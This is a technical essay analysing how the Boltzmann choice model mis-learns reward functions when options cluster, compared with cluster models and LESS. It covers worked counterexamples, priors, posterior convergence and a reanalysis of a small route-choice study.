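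Shah then argues for the general case. Suppose the person picks an option in a small cluster, and θ₁ gives that cluster a higher exponentiated reward than θ₂, so the choice favours θ₁. The Boltzmann model gives the small cluster a low weight, and θ₂ gives it a low reward. Compared with the cluster model's equal weights, the Boltzmann weights are therefore probably better aligned with e₂ than with e₁. This raises the ratio of cosines, so the Boltzmann model updates too strongly towards θ₁.

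Shah himself says "probably" and adds that the alignment is not guaranteed. We can infer little about the angle between two vectors with many entries from one matching entry, since the others can take any values.

His premise also has a gap that he doesn't mention. Adding a constant to every reward under a hypothesis leaves its choice probabilities unchanged but multiplies every exponentiated reward by the same number. In the example, adding ln 4 to both rewards under "prefers right" changes its exponentiated rewards from (1, 3) to (4, 12). The left route now has 4 under "prefers right" and only 3 under "prefers left", so by Shah's comparison, going left should favour "prefers right". But the Bayes factor still favours "prefers left" by 3 to 1.

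The cosines don't have this problem, because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction. The premise is also easy to repair by scaling each vector of exponentiated rewards so that its entries add up to one. The entries are then the cluster model's choice probabilities, and the premise becomes that θ₁ makes the chosen cluster more probable than θ₂ does, which is what favouring θ₁ ought to mean.

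### Expected cluster size

The same rescaling gives a simpler exact result. The algebra that follows is not Shah's, though it starts from his odds. Divide the Boltzmann normaliser for a hypothesis θ by the cluster model's normaliser for the same θ:

Σ n_k e(k) / Σ e(k) = Σ n_k P(k | θ) = N(θ).

Here P(k | θ) is the probability of cluster k under the cluster model, so N(θ) is the expected size of the cluster a person with reward function θ would pick. The Boltzmann normaliser is therefore N(θ) times the cluster model's. Substituting this in the Bayes factor gives

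Boltzmann Bayes factor for θ₁ over θ₂ = cluster-model Bayes factor × N(θ₂) / N(θ₁).

In the example, someone who prefers the left picks the cluster of size 1 with probability 0.75 and the cluster of size 3 with probability 0.25, so the expected size is 1.5. For someone who prefers the right, the expected size is 2.5. The correction is 2.5/1.5 = 5/3, as before.

The chosen option doesn't appear in the correction. Whichever way the person goes, the Boltzmann model multiplies the odds of "prefers left" by an extra 5/3. If the person goes left, the true evidence points the same way and the observer over-learns. If the person goes right, the true evidence points the other way and the observer under-learns. The Boltzmann model is thus biased towards the reward function with the smaller expected cluster size, and this bias is present before the person does anything. (It also recurs each time the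 person chooses from the same set.)

The formula also limits the size of the error, because an expected size must lie between the smallest and largest cluster sizes. With sizes 1 and 3, the correction must lie between 1/3 and 3 for any pair of reward functions. If the largest cluster has a thousand times as many members as the smallest, the limit is a thousand, which still allows a large error.

Within this limit, the correction depends on β. Doubling β in the example squares the exponentiated rewards, giving (9, 1) and (1, 9). The expected sizes move apart, to 1.2 and 2.8. The correction for going left rises from 1.7 to 2.3, while the cluster model's Bayes factor rises from 3 to 9. As β grows further, that Bayes factor increases without bound, but the correction never passes 3. At β = 0, both hypotheses predict the same random behaviour, so the correction is one and the person's choice isn't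 evidence for either hypothesis in either model.

If people follow the Boltzmann model, the cluster model is wrong and the correction applies in reverse. An observer who assumes clusters would then learn too little when the person goes left, using a Bayes factor of 3 instead of the correct 5. For nested logit, whose cluster weights are n_c^μ, the expected value of n_c^μ replaces the expected size. At μ = 0.5, going left has a Bayes factor of 3.9.

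### Where the sparse-region rule holds

The formula makes it possible to say when the rule is right. Let p be the cluster model's probability of the chosen cluster c under some hypothesis. Let M be the expected size of the cluster the person would pick if they picked a different one. Then

N(θ) = p × n_c + (1 − p) × M.

A choice favours θ₁ over θ₂ when p is higher under θ₁. If M is the same under both hypotheses and larger than n_c, a higher p means a smaller expected size, so N(θ₁) is below N(θ₂) and the observer over-learns. If M is the same but smaller than n_c, the observer under-learns. Bobu and colleagues' rule predicts both results.

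M must be the same when there are only two clusters, since the person has only one other cluster to pick. It is also the same when all the rejected clusters have equal size. In these cases the rule has no exceptions, and the Boltzmann model always moves the odds in the right direction, though by the wrong amount.

With three clusters of different sizes, M can vary with the hypothesis, and the rule can fail. For example, a room with a rug in the middle might have one route round the rug on the left, one straight across it, and ten near-identical routes round it on the right, so the clusters have sizes 1, 1 and 10. The person goes left, which is as sparse a choice as this room allows. The conclusion an observer should draw depends on the hypotheses being compared, and each row of the table compares a different pair. The numbers in brackets are the exponentiated rewards for left, across and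 right.

| θ₁ | θ₂ | Expected sizes under θ₁ and θ₂ | Cluster-model Bayes factor | Boltzmann Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers left (4, 1, 1) | Prefers right (1, 1, 4) | 2.5 and 7 | 4 | 11.2 |
| Prefers left (4, 1, 1) | Prefers going across (1, 4, 1) | 2.5 and 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Avoids the rug (4, 1, 4) | Prefers going across (1, 4, 1) | 5 and 2.5 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Avoids the rug and prefers right (4, 1, 8) | Prefers going across (1, 4, 1) | 6.5 and 2.5 | 1.85 | 0.71 |

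When the observer is deciding whether the person prefers left or right, the Boltzmann model learns too much by a factor of 2.8, as the rule predicts. If the alternative to left is going across instead, the two models agree exactly. The choice, the region and θ₁ are the same in both cases, but with the new rival hypothesis, the expected sizes under the two hypotheses are equal.

The comparison between avoiding the rug and preferring to cross it contradicts the rule. Going left is evidence that the person avoids the rug, with a correct Bayes factor of 2.67, but the Boltzmann model gives half that. Someone who avoids the rug likes the right side just as much as the left, and the model counts the ten routes on the right as ten separate alternatives. This lowers the probability that such a person goes left from 4/9 to 4/45. For someone who prefers to cross the rug, the probability falls proportionally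 less, from 1/6 to 1/15. So the observer learns too little from a choice in a sparse region.

These figures also refute the short argument about unlikely observations. Starting from even odds, the average probability of going left is 0.31 under the cluster model and 0.08 under the Boltzmann model. The observation is about four times less likely under the Boltzmann model, yet it leads to a smaller update under that model.

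In the last row, the Boltzmann model updates in the wrong direction. The hypothesis here is that the person avoids the rug and likes the right side twice as much as the left, measured in exponentiated reward. Walking round the rug on the left counts somewhat against the preference for the right side, but the cluster model still favours this hypothesis over "prefers going across", by 1.85 to 1. The Boltzmann model favours "prefers going across", by 1.4 to 1. An observer who starts from even odds should become 65% confident that the person avoids the rug, but with the Boltzmann model their confidence falls to 41%.

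A reversal like this can happen only when the evidence is weak relative to the difference in cluster size. The cluster model's Bayes factor has to be smaller than N(θ₁)/N(θ₂), which is 2.6 in the last row. A Bayes factor above 10 could never reverse in this room, because no correction can exceed the ratio of the largest cluster's size to the smallest's.

The other half of the rule, about dense regions, fails in a similar way. Suppose there are ten routes on the left, ten on the right and one across, and the person goes left. Let the exponentiated rewards for left, across and right be (2, 7, 1) under θ₁ and (1, 1, 8) under θ₂. In the cluster model, the probability of going left is 0.2 under θ₁ and 0.1 under θ₂, a Bayes factor of 2. The expected cluster sizes are 3.7 under θ₁ and 9.1 under θ₂, so the Boltzmann model gives a Bayes factor of 4.9. The observer therefore over-learns, even though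 no cluster is denser than the one the person chose.

### How good is "probably"?

The counterexamples don't show how often the rule fails, which depends on the reward functions the observer considers. One assumption makes Shah's "probably" precise.

Suppose the observer's hypotheses treat the rejected clusters alike, so that a rejected cluster's size is unrelated to its reward. For any given p, the average of M over the hypotheses is then the simple average of the rejected clusters' sizes. In the room with sizes 1, 1 and 10, this is 5.5 when the person goes left. The average expected size is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 2.8 for hypotheses with p = 0.6, and 4.6 for those with p = 0.2. So reward functions that explain the choice better tend to have smaller expected sizes, and the tendency is stronger the more the sizes differ. "Sparse" can therefore be defined to mean that the chosen cluster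 is smaller than the average of the others.

Bobu and colleagues' explanation in terms of neighbours is correct for a dense region, where the high-reward alternatives that make the normaliser large are near copies of the chosen path. But any option with a high reward under the hypothesis adds to the normaliser in the same way, wherever it is. The ten routes on the right are not neighbours of the route on the left, yet they still count against the hypothesis that the person avoids the rug, since that hypothesis gives them the same reward as the left route.

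The assumption that size and reward are unrelated is doubtful for robots. Rewards usually depend on a few features, and options that share a feature share its reward. So the rule will usually hold if the hypotheses differ on a feature that separates the sparse region from the dense one, such as left versus right, but it can easily fail if they differ on a feature that the chosen option shares with a dense region elsewhere, such as avoiding the rug.

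A person might guide a robot arm along a path near the limit of a joint's range, where paths have few neighbours, while keeping the arm well away from a laptop. The Boltzmann model probably over-learns about whether the person likes that posture of the arm. Whether it over-learns or under-learns about the person's wish to avoid the laptop depends on how many of the paths in the middle of the range also avoid it. If most of them do, a person who cares about the laptop has a large expected cluster size, and the model may under-learn that preference from the same demonstration. So a designer can't say that the robot will over-learn from a demonstration without specifying which preference the robot is inferring.

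### More than two reward functions

Real learners compare many reward functions at once. The formula for two hypotheses applies to each pair, which gives

Boltzmann posterior of θ ∝ cluster-model posterior of θ / N(θ).

After rescaling, reward functions whose expected size is below a threshold end up with too much probability, and those above it with too little. The threshold is the harmonic mean of the expected sizes, weighted by the cluster model's posterior.

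To see this in the two-direction example, with one route on the left and three on the right, add a third hypothesis, that the person doesn't care which way they go. Its expected cluster size is 2. Start with equal belief in all three and let the person go left:

| Hypothesis | Expected cluster size | Cluster-model posterior | Boltzmann posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers left | 1.5 | 50% | 59% |
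| Doesn't care | 2 | 33% | 29% |
| Prefers right | 2.5 | 17% | 12% |

The dividing line is at about 1.76, so only "prefers left" gains. "Over-learning" keeps its ordinary meaning here, because the evidence also favours the hypothesis that gains too much. Shah suggests judging the error by its effect on the reward function the observer is moving towards, since the robot will end up acting on that one. This is a sensible convention when there are many hypotheses, but it leaves out errors among the rest. In the table, for example, "doesn't care" is ahead of "prefers right" by 2 to 1 under the cluster model and by 2.5 to 1 under the Boltzmann model.

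### Measuring the size of an update

Which of two updates is larger can depend on how they are measured. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem*, a student passes an exam, which supports two hypotheses about which courses the student took. The probability of the first hypothesis rises by a factor of 1.88 and that of the second by 1.42, but their odds rise by factors of 2.16 and 106.2, so the order reverses. The figures imply that the first hypothesis began at about 13% and the second at about 70%. A hypothesis at 70% can't double in probability, but its odds can grow without limit as it approaches certainty.

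This ambiguity doesn't affect the direction of the errors above. Each error is a difference between two updates of the same hypothesis from the same prior, so the update with the higher posterior has both the larger ratio of probabilities and the larger ratio of odds. The ambiguity does matter when comparing errors after different choices. In the example with sizes 1 and 3, the odds are wrong by a factor of 5/3 whichever way the person goes, but the observer's confidence in the favoured hypothesis is 8 percentage points too high after the person goes left and 11 points too low after the person goes right.

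Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a different measure for a closely related problem, in which the robot is wrong about which options the person could choose. They subtract the entropy of the robot's posterior from the entropy of the correct posterior. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is, so a positive difference means the robot is overconfident and a negative one means it is underconfident. By this measure, starting from even odds, the Boltzmann observer is overconfident by 0.16 bits after the person goes left and underconfident by 0.13 bits after the person goes right.

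Entropy ignores which hypothesis the belief favours, though. For the person who avoids the rug and prefers the right side, the correct posterior was 65% and the Boltzmann posterior 41%. Judged by entropy alone, the observer is slightly underconfident (a difference of −0.04 bits), but it actually favours the wrong hypothesis. Besides entropy, Freedman and Shah's paper measures how much reward the robot loses by acting on its mistaken belief, and finds cases where a wrong choice set pushes the robot towards the opposite of the true reward.

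### The correction for LESS

The same algebra goes through for LESS, with its similarity sum S(ξ) = Σ s(ξ, ξ′) in place of the cluster size. The Boltzmann normaliser divided by the LESS normaliser is the expected value of S under LESS, so the Boltzmann Bayes factor for θ₁ over θ₂ equals the LESS Bayes factor multiplied by

(expected S under θ₂) / (expected S under θ₁).

If people follow LESS, the Boltzmann model is biased towards reward functions that would lead people to less crowded trajectories.

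The bandwidth σ determines how much of the error LESS removes. In the earlier example of four routes at 0, 9, 10 and 11 on a single feature, with "prefers left" and "prefers right" as the hypotheses, going left has a Bayes factor of 3 under the cluster model and 5 under the Boltzmann model. LESS gives 3.1 at σ = 3 and 3.8 at σ = 1. It also gives 3.8 at σ ≈ 5.75, the value the repaired bandwidth rule selects, so LESS with that rule removes about 60% of the gap between 5 and 3.

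A designer can estimate these expected values without summing over every option, because each is a ratio of two normalisers and statisticians have standard methods for estimating such ratios. The simplest is importance sampling, which here means drawing trajectories from the LESS model under a given reward function and averaging their similarity sums. *Estimating Ratios of Normalizing Constants Using Linked Importance Sampling* explains that this method has a stricter requirement than its alternatives, and gives a case where it converges to 1/3 when the true ratio is 2/3.

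The sampling distribution must cover everything the other distribution covers. In principle the cluster model and LESS both meet this requirement, because they give every option some probability. A finite sample may still miss a large cluster that is rarely picked. If a cluster has a million members and the cluster model picks it one time in ten thousand, it adds 100 to the expected size, but a sample of a thousand draws will usually not include it. The estimate would then be far too low, and the designer would see no sign of the error in the sample. Bridge sampling reduces this risk by using an intermediate distribution that overlaps both of the others. For clusters, nested logit with μ = 0.5 is a natural candidate, since its weights are the geometric mean of the cluster model's and the Boltzmann model's.

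## Do more choices or a better prior remove the difference?

The correction for cluster size applies each time the person chooses from the same set, so its effect can grow with more choices. More data or a good reward prior may not remove the error, because the learner has two priors. These are the reward prior, P(θ), and the cluster weights, which act as a prior over options.

Bayes' rule uses the reward prior once and the cluster weights at every choice. After one choice, the Boltzmann posterior of θ is proportional to the cluster-model posterior divided by N(θ), the expected cluster size. After T choices from the same set, the division has happened T times:

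Boltzmann posterior of θ ∝ cluster-model posterior of θ × N(θ)^(−T).

A Boltzmann learner therefore reaches the same beliefs as a cluster-model learner that started from the prior P(θ) × N(θ)^(−T). The factor N(θ)^(−T) compounds as T grows, so it eventually outweighs any fixed reward prior P(θ) that gives both hypotheses some probability.

### Four left, six right

The earlier example has one route on the left and three on the right. Under "prefers left", the exponentiated rewards are 3 for left and 1 for right, and under "prefers right" they are swapped. The person goes left four times and right six times.

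Under the cluster model, each trip to the left multiplies the odds of "prefers left" by 3 and each trip to the right divides them by 3. The ten trips favour "prefers right" by 9 to 1. The Boltzmann model multiplies the odds of "prefers left" by an extra 5/3 per trip, or about 165 over ten trips, so it favours "prefers left" by about 18 to 1.

The designer would need prior odds of 165 to 1 for "prefers right" to cancel that factor. The required odds rise to about 27,000 to 1 after 20 trips and above 10²² to 1 after 100. Someone who knew the choice set and the number of trips in advance could write down the right prior, but that prior would simply encode the cluster model's likelihood, and it would be wrong after one more trip.

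A learner using the Boltzmann model favours "prefers left" whenever the person goes left more than about 27% of the time. A person who follows the cluster model, and prefers the right exactly as strongly as the "prefers right" hypothesis assumes, goes left 25% of the time, so the learner reaches the correct answer, but slowly. It takes about 78 trips on average to reach odds of 20 to 1, compared with five or six under the cluster model. If the person's preference for the right is a little weaker, more trips make the learner surer of the wrong hypothesis.

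### An error of ln 3

With only two hypotheses, the learner can't represent a mild preference. Suppose instead that the reward of left minus the reward of right can be any number d, and let f be the share of trips on which the person goes left. The best-fitting d satisfies

- ln(f / (1 − f)) = β d under the cluster model,
- ln(f / (1 − f)) = β d − ln 3 under the Boltzmann model.

Someone who follows the cluster model and is indifferent between the sides goes left half the time, so the left-hand side of the equation is zero. The cluster-model learner infers that d is zero, while the Boltzmann learner infers that left is better by ln 3, about 1.10, when β is 1. The Boltzmann learner also gets the direction of preference wrong for anyone who goes right more than 50% but less than 75% of the time.

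For other cluster sizes, the error is the natural logarithm of the size ratio, divided by β. This grows slowly. When β = 1, a cluster with a thousand times as many members as its rival produces an error of 6.9. In general, a wrong model of the person can cause larger errors than this. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, though under further assumptions the reward error is at most proportional to the model error.

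Changing the assumed β rescales the error but cannot change its sign. Assuming β = 2 halves the error to 0.55, but it also halves every other inferred reward. Suppose the person's choices also imply, at β = 1, that each step lowers the reward by 0.5. The supposed preference for the left is then worth 2.2 steps, whatever β is assumed. A robot acting on it would take a two-step detour to the left for someone who doesn't mind which side it uses. The error does shrink relative to the other rewards if the person really is more reliable. If each step lowered the inferred reward by 5, the same 1.10 would be worth only about a fifth of a step.

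### The gradient in feature space

When rewards are weighted sums of features, there is a simple picture of how each choice moves the learner. Write φ for a feature vector, so that R = θ·φ. The gradient of the log-likelihood, which points in the direction that θ should move to make the choice more probable, is

β × (φ of the chosen option − the model's expected φ).

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derives this gradient for a Boltzmann model of whole paths. The cluster model's gradient has the same form, but its expectation uses the cluster model's own probabilities.

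A learner with no opinion yet has θ = 0, and every option has the same reward. The expected φ is then the plain average over options in the Boltzmann model, and the plain average over clusters in the cluster model. Give the left route the feature −1 and the right-hand routes +1, with β = 1:

| | Boltzmann model | Cluster model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected feature at θ = 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient after going left | −1.5 | −1 |
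| Gradient after going right | +0.5 | +1 |

With more features, the gradient is an arrow from a central point to the chosen option. The cluster model puts that point at the centre of the clusters, while the Boltzmann model puts it at the centre of all the options, which is nearer the dense regions. This shift adds the same displacement to every arrow, lengthening those to sparse regions on the far side and shortening those to dense ones. One trip each way should leave the learner's estimate unchanged, but the Boltzmann gradients sum to −1.

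The expected features change as θ moves away from zero. The fit is best where the gradients of all the choices sum to zero, which happens when the model's expected features equal the average features of the choices. Statisticians call this moment matching. If the person goes left half the time, the average feature is 0. With three routes on one side and one on the other, the Boltzmann model produces an average of 0 only at θ = −0.55, which gives the error of 1.10 again.

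Ziebart and colleagues present matching expected features as a guarantee that the learner performs as well as the person did, whatever the person's true reward weights. This holds for a learner that keeps choosing at random from the fitted distribution, with the same options available. In the example, that learner goes left half the time, as the person does, but a robot that maximises the learned reward always goes left. A designer who tests the Boltzmann model only on the choices it learned from will see nothing wrong. But if someone closes two of the right-hand routes, the model predicts that the person will now go left 75% of the time, while the cluster model still predicts 50%.

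### Which preferences absorb the error

To fit someone who follows the cluster model, the Boltzmann learner has to lower the reward of each cluster by (1/β) ln n_c. It can do this only through its available features, so it may misestimate a preference that seems unrelated to crowding.

Consider the room with one route on the left, one across the rug and ten on the right. Let the features be side (−1, 0 and +1) and rug (0, 1 and 0). The person has no preference and takes each of the three ways a third of the time. To fit these choices, the Boltzmann learner must make each right-hand route worse than the left one by ln 10, or 2.30, so it gives side a weight of −1.15. That weight alone would put the middle of the room 1.15 below the left. But the person crosses the rug as often as they go left, so the learner gives rug a weight of +1.15 to make up the difference. The learner therefore infers,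 wrongly, that the person likes walking on the rug. If the robot had to choose between two routes through the middle of another room, one with a rug and one without, it would choose the one with the rug.

Road networks may produce a subtler version. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to trips by taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with features such as road type, speed and turns. In a street grid, the number of nearly equivalent paths grows roughly exponentially with the number of road segments, so the logarithm of that number grows roughly in proportion to the segments. A fixed cost per segment can absorb it almost perfectly. Ziebart and colleagues did learn such a cost, 1.4 seconds per segment, and remark that it helps to penalise paths made of many short roads. Part of it is surely real, since junctions take time. But if drivers treat the many zigzags through a grid as one route, some of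 the 1.4 seconds is compensation for counting each zigzag separately. (They fitted the model within a smaller class of reasonably good paths, which probably reduces the effect.)

### What a reward prior can do

*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the usual reward priors: a uniform one if the designer knows only the range of the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplacian one if the designer expects them to lie close to particular values. Either of the last two, centred on zero, holds the error down while choices are few. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1 on the reward difference d, and an indifferent person who goes left on half the trips, the Boltzmann learner's most probable value of d develops like this:

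| Trips | Most probable d |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 1.06 |
| No limit | 1.10 |

The correct value of the weight θ is 0 throughout. A Laplacian prior delays the error for longer but doesn't prevent it. It pulls θ towards zero with a constant force, so the most probable value stays at exactly zero until the size of the summed gradient exceeds that force. Each trip adds −0.5 to the gradient on average, and a prior with scale 0.1 pulls with a force of 10, so it suppresses the error for the first 20 trips. A stronger prior doesn't solve the problem, because it would suppress a real preference of the same size just as well.

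Priors also differ in how they treat the scale of the rewards. Since choices identify only the product βθ, doubling β under a Gaussian prior on θ has the same effect as doubling the prior's standard deviation. The data then determine the length of the vector βθ, and the learner infers that a person who chooses very consistently has strong preferences.

Other designers fix the length of θ, so β alone sets the strength of preference. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) rescales every candidate weight vector to length one and sets β to 1. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) uses a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards are positive and sum to one, and describes the clear separation of reward from β as an advantage. The drawback is that β then has to be about right. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), where the reward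 weights also sum to one, the log-odds of a preference would be limited to the range from −1 to 1 without a separate temperature (1/β).

Fixing the length can exclude the true hypothesis. With a single feature, the only vectors of length one are −1 and +1, so indifference is not among the hypotheses. The running example uses this prior with β = 0.55. If the person is indifferent, the Boltzmann learner multiplies the odds of "prefers left" by 25/9 for every two trips, one each way, and becomes nearly certain that the person prefers left. The cluster-model learner's odds are 3 raised to the number of left trips minus right trips. This difference is a random walk, so the odds keep swinging between strong support for each side. Letting the learner estimate β as well fixes the problem for the cluster model, which finds that β is zero, but the Boltzmann model still settles on "prefers left" with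 β = 0.55.

### Where the posterior settles

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, a posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values even when none of its hypotheses is true. This set depends on the model, the values the prior allows and how the data actually arise. It may have more than one member, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges to any distribution over the set, as with the random walk above.

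The members of the set are typically the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the person picks option c with probability p(c) and the hypothesis gives it q(c), the divergence is

Σ p(c) ln(p(c) / q(c)).

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates near the points that minimise this quantity, among those the prior allows. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, construct examples in which a seemingly natural condition on the prior is too weak to guarantee this. The conditions matter less here because a Boltzmann model with linear rewards and a fixed choice set is an exponential model, and Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found exponential models to be well behaved under mild assumptions.

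Suppose a person goes left 40% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, "prefers left" predicts 50% and has a divergence of 0.02, while "prefers right" predicts 10% and has a divergence of 0.31. Under the cluster model, the divergences are 0.27 for "prefers left" and 0.05 for "prefers right". Each learner moves towards the hypothesis that predicts the observed choices better under its own model, so the two move towards opposite hypotheses, as in the earlier result.

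So a reward prior can change what the inference converges to with more choices only by assigning some reward functions zero probability. To rule out "prefers left" safely, a designer would already have to know that the person doesn't prefer left, and would then not need the data.

When d can be any number, the smallest divergence is zero, at a value of d that is wrong by 1.10. The posterior narrows around that value as trips accumulate. With a flat prior and an indifferent person, its 95% interval after 10 trips runs from about −0.1 to 2.3, which still includes the truth. After 100 trips it runs from 0.7 to 1.5, which does not. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) describes another problem, that a misspecified posterior can have the wrong width even when its centre is right. In this example only the centre is wrong, so methods that widen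 an overconfident posterior would not correct it.

### When the difference disappears

The two models agree about every reward function if all clusters have the same size, because N(θ) is then constant. Comparisons between two options with different features always meet this condition, since each cluster contains one option. A designer can therefore avoid the disagreement by asking for comparisons instead of demonstrations. Near copies can disturb learning from comparisons in another way, but the correction that *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes also makes no difference when the alternatives are evenly spread. Cluster sizes also don't affect a learner that keeps only the inequalities implied by perfect choice, as *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) does for comparisons by a noiseless teacher.

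If the sizes differ, the models still agree about any two reward functions with equal expected sizes, however many choices the person makes. In the room with the rug, "prefers left" and "prefers going across" were two such reward functions.

Varying the choice sets is the last way the difference could disappear. Each set has its own N(θ), and the models agree if the product of these is the same for every θ. Suppose every trip through the room with one route on the left and three on the right is paired with a trip through the mirror-image room. The expected sizes are 1.5 and 2.5 for "prefers left" and 2.5 and 1.5 for "prefers right", so both products are 3.75 and the Boltzmann model no longer favours either side.

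The Boltzmann learner still gets the strength of preference wrong. For "doesn't care", both expected sizes are 2 and their product is 4 instead of 3.75, so each pair of trips counts slightly too much against indifference. If the person prefers the left by 1.10 and follows the cluster model, the learner's estimate settles at 1.40. Mirror images cancel the average error in the log-odds, but the probabilities depend nonlinearly on the log-odds, so the learner has to exaggerate d to match the person's average behaviour.

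Variation of this kind also has to break the link between crowding and features, which may not happen in real tasks. For example, paths near the limit of a joint's range are sparse in every task the robot performs. When Bobu and colleagues pooled the demonstrations of 12 people for each task, the Boltzmann posterior became more consistent than LESS's across random samples of trajectories. They leave open whether the Boltzmann model is preferable when there are enough varied demonstrations. The algebra gives some reason to doubt that it is, because twelve demonstrations of the same task share a choice set and so each adds a bias in the same direction. Posteriors can agree closely because they share this bias.

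Varying the choice sets can even make estimates worse. In *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models*, Ackerberg and Rysman (2002) examine data in which different consumers face different numbers of products. Standard models, including logit and nested logit, fix in advance how much an added product counts. Differences in the number of products then affect the estimated response to price, and can appear to identify it even when relative prices never vary. The resulting bias is sometimes very large in their simulations. They propose adding a function of the number of products to the model and estimating it.

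The same remedy works for clusters. Adding μ ln n_c to the reward term βR(c) gives the nested-logit weight n_c^μ, and the learner can estimate μ along with θ. To do so, it needs choice sets in which cluster sizes vary separately from the features. McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, points out that if a model has a separate constant for each neighbourhood, the effect of that constant cannot be separated from the effect of the number of homes there. Similarly, a learner that sees only one room cannot tell a liking for the left from a low weight on the right-hand routes, because both predict the same trips.

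McFadden also reports Steven Lerman's estimate from a study of how households in Washington, D.C. choose a neighbourhood. The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of homes was 0.492, with a standard error of 0.094, so it differs clearly from both the cluster model's 0 and the Boltzmann model's 1. If people chose routes the same way, both learners would misjudge an indifferent person by about the same amount. The Boltzmann learner would infer that left is better by 0.56, and the cluster-model learner that right is better by 0.54. But the homes in a neighbourhood differ from one another far more than three paths round the same side of an obstacle do, so the coefficient for routes could well be closer to 0.

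## Do people choose among clusters or among single options?

Lerman's estimate for neighbourhoods falls about halfway between the two models. For routes round an obstacle, the most direct evidence is the small online study that Bobu and colleagues ran before they applied LESS to robots.

### The route study

To predict how often people will go left, both models need a value for how much people like each route, and nobody can observe that value. Instructions don't solve the problem, because someone told to take a short path and avoid the obstacle may also like turning left or keeping well clear of the obstacle. Bobu and colleagues therefore measured the preference in a control group and used it to predict the choices of a second group.

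Eighty people in the United States took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person saw one grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose one of the paths drawn on it. The control group saw one path on the left and one on the right, mirror images of equal length. The second group saw the same two paths and two more on the right, with the same length, colour and number of turns. Both groups also saw a longer path straight through the obstacle, which served as an attention test. Three people failed it, which left 40 in the control group and 37 in the second.

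In the control group, 47.5% went left, so the exponentiated reward of the left path is 0.905 times that of the right path. With three equally good paths on the right, the Boltzmann model predicts that 0.905 / (0.905 + 3), or 23%, will go left. For LESS, Bobu and colleagues gave the left path a density of one and each right-hand path a density of three, instead of calculating similarity sums. This makes LESS equivalent to the plain cluster model, so it still predicts 47.5%. Of the people given these four paths, 41% went left.

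| Model | Predicted share going left | Chi-square (N = 37) | p | Equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 23% | 6.27 | below 0.05 | 0.39 |
| LESS | 47.5% | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

The chi-square test, which measures how far the observed counts are from the predicted ones, rejects the Boltzmann prediction but not the LESS prediction. But a small sample can fail to reject a wrong prediction, so Bobu and colleagues added an equivalence test, which can provide positive evidence that a prediction is close. They had no view in advance on what counts as close, so they reported the smallest distance within which the data could establish a match. That distance was 0.22 for LESS and 0.39 for Boltzmann, or about 16 and 28 percentage points when there are two outcomes. The data therefore fit LESS better, but they show only that the true share is within about 16 points of its prediction.

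### Allowing for error in the control group

Both tests treat the 47.5% as exact, although it is an estimate from 40 people. The following recalculation, which is not in the paper, allows for that. The percentages imply that 19 of 40 people went left in the control group and 15 of 37 in the second group, and these counts reproduce both chi-square values. The log-odds of going left were 0.28 lower in the second group, with a standard error of 0.46. The cluster model predicts no difference, and the Boltzmann model predicts a drop of ln 3, or 1.10. The result is 0.6 standard errors from the cluster model's prediction and 1.8 from the Boltzmann model's, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

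So the study doesn't rule out the Boltzmann model. If 57% of people would go left when there is one path on each side, the model predicts that 30% would go left when there are three paths on the right. Even if the model were correct, samples of this size would differ from those two figures by at least as much as the study's results did about one time in twelve.

The same counts give an estimated cluster weight of 1.33. A fall of 0.28 in log-odds means that the three right-hand paths together drew as many people as 1.33 separate paths would. In nested logit this is a μ of 0.26, compared with 0.49 for Lerman's neighbourhoods. The 95% interval for the weight runs from 0.54 to 3.27, so it includes both the cluster model's 1 and the Boltzmann model's 3. If the weight is 1.33 and β is 1, the Boltzmann learner would infer that an indifferent person finds left better by 0.82, and the cluster-model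 learner would infer that they find right better by 0.28. Telling 1.33 apart from 1 with the usual 80% power would take about 800 people in each group.

Bobu and colleagues also tested the shares of all four paths separately and got chi-square values of 9.72 for the Boltzmann model and 5.76 for LESS. They print both with one degree of freedom, which would reject LESS as well. This must be a slip, because four paths give three degrees of freedom, and their p value for LESS, 0.12, is correct for three. The two chi-square values also imply that 11 or 12 of the 22 people who went right took the same path, which they identify as the one that keeps longest to the right-hand edge of the grid. Both predictions assume that the three paths on the right were equally good, in which case a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine. If people really preferred that path, the assumption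 is wrong, and the Boltzmann prediction of 23% is too low if the favourite was the original path and probably too high if it was an added one.

The design has two other limits. Each person chose only once, so a steady share choosing the left could come from people who treat the right-hand paths as one option, or from people who always go round the same side. Participants also saw a picture of finished paths in two visible groups, which someone guiding a robot arm does not see. Bobu and colleagues call the data simplistic and ask for studies in more realistic settings.

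### Elimination by aspects and the similarity effect

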